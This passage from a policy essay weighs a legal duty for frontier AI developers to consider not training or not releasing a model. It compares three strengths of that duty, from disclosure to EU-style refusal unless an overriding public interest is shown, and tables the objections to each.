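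Winter and Bullock also doubt that restrictions in democracies would reduce the overall danger, because research would almost certainly continue in authoritarian countries. This is the argument about rivals, applied to governments. A developer can estimate when a foreign competitor will catch up, but it is poorly placed to judge the effects on national security and has an obvious conflict of interest. The government could assess those effects and keep its analysis secret where necessary. Secret analysis is harder to challenge, so officials should at least publish how much weight they gave it.

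### Can the law ask this of a private company?

The few companies whose models could cause a disaster should have to weigh not training or not releasing them. A frontier model's failure could harm people who never bought it or agreed to the risk, and environmental law already makes private developers study their projects when the harm would fall on others. The duty shouldn't cover everyone who develops AI, because companies don't act on the public's behalf as public authorities do, and so don't normally owe the public an explanation. A baker, for example, doesn't have to justify opening another bakery, whose failure would harm mainly its owners and staff.

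In the United States, companies might also argue that a law forcing them to publish opinions about the social value of their products violates their freedom of speech. A law that required only facts and forecasts would probably be safer from that challenge.

A duty to weigh not training or not releasing a model would be harder to enforce than NEPA. People can sue an agency that ignores NEPA, but a company that needs no permit makes its decision privately, and no court will review its reasoning unless a statute provides for it. Even then, judges would know little about frontier models and might defer to the company as they now defer to agencies.

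Monitors and regulators could do some of this work. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, wants to make "truly independent monitors" compulsory inside AI companies. A monitor who saw a company's plans could tell whether it bought the computing power for a model before or after considering not training it. A regulator could fine companies that published nothing or left out evidence they had.

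*Who Can Say No?* expresses the hope that customers, insurers and investors will reward companies that can explain their decisions. But it acknowledges that if those groups do not ask for explanations, the first company to adopt good governance pays for it and gets nothing in return. The law would then have to impose the same cost on its competitors.

### Three strengths of duty

Legislators could choose among three versions of the duty. The weakest would require a developer to disclose what it expects to happen without the model. A stronger one would require the developer to compare that future with the other options in equal depth, name the least harmful option and explain its choice if it picked a different one. The strongest would follow EU habitats law and forbid a model that might cause certain kinds of harm unless no alternative existed and an overriding public interest required the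 model.

The table shows how serious each objection remains after the replies above.

| Objection | Disclose | Compare and give reasons | Refuse unless an overriding public interest is shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows the model's abilities before training | Minor | Moderate; the company must revise its analysis | Severe; doubt alone can lead to refusal |
| Nobody can add up the benefits | Minor | Moderate; ranges are often enough | Severe; the decision depends on them |
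| The company chooses a convenient purpose | Moderate | Severe without a reviewer | Moderate if the authority defines the purpose |
| The analysis becomes a ritual | Severe | Moderate | Minor |
| Delay costs lives or national advantage | Minor | Minor, unless lawsuits can halt training | Severe |
| Nobody outside the company reviews the decision | Severe | Severe without a reviewer | Minor; a public authority decides |

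A duty to disclose would be the easiest to adopt. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. A legislature could have companies add a description of the future without the model to the documents those laws already require. Winter and Bullock could probably accept this, since they want governments to collect better information now and avoid restrictions until they are clearly needed. The law would have to make companies cover the benefits of not proceeding as well as the harms, or they could fill the section with harms such as missed medical discoveries.

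If companies also had to compare the options and give reasons, they would find it harder to hide a weak case. A developer could still write that not training the model was the least harmful option, and then train it. But it would have to name the benefit that justified the extra risk, and a reviewer could ask for evidence. Most of the remaining objections to this version concern who reviews the assessment. Without an independent reviewer, the company would define the purpose, estimate the figures and approve its own conclusion.

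Only the strongest version of this requirement would let an authority stop a model. Some legal scholars support something close to it, in which companies would need a licence before developing a new system. They argue that when nobody can estimate the chance of a catastrophe, governments should choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. That rule favours not training only if the worst outcome of training, human extinction, is worse than anything that could happen without the model. If extinction could also happen without it, through a rival's model or a pandemic that the model would have prevented, the rule favours neither option and the authority would have to estimate probabilities after all.

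A regulator would also need expert staff. Winter and Bullock think governments have been very bad at predicting technology. Their example is a 1992 American law on home recording, which the personal computer made almost obsolete soon after it passed. They estimate that recruiting experts and setting up secure testing would take years. Without them, the regulator would have to refuse almost everything or trust what companies told it.

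A legislature could limit the damage from bad predictions by applying the test only to a short list of disasters. Most models would then need only the comparison. But the authority would still face strong pressure to approve the most capable models, because governments want those most for defence and economic growth. Lawmakers could also declare in advance that frontier models serve an overriding public interest, as the EU has done for renewable energy. A developer could then meet the strictest of the three duties without explaining why anybody needed its model, unless the test for alternatives remained in force.
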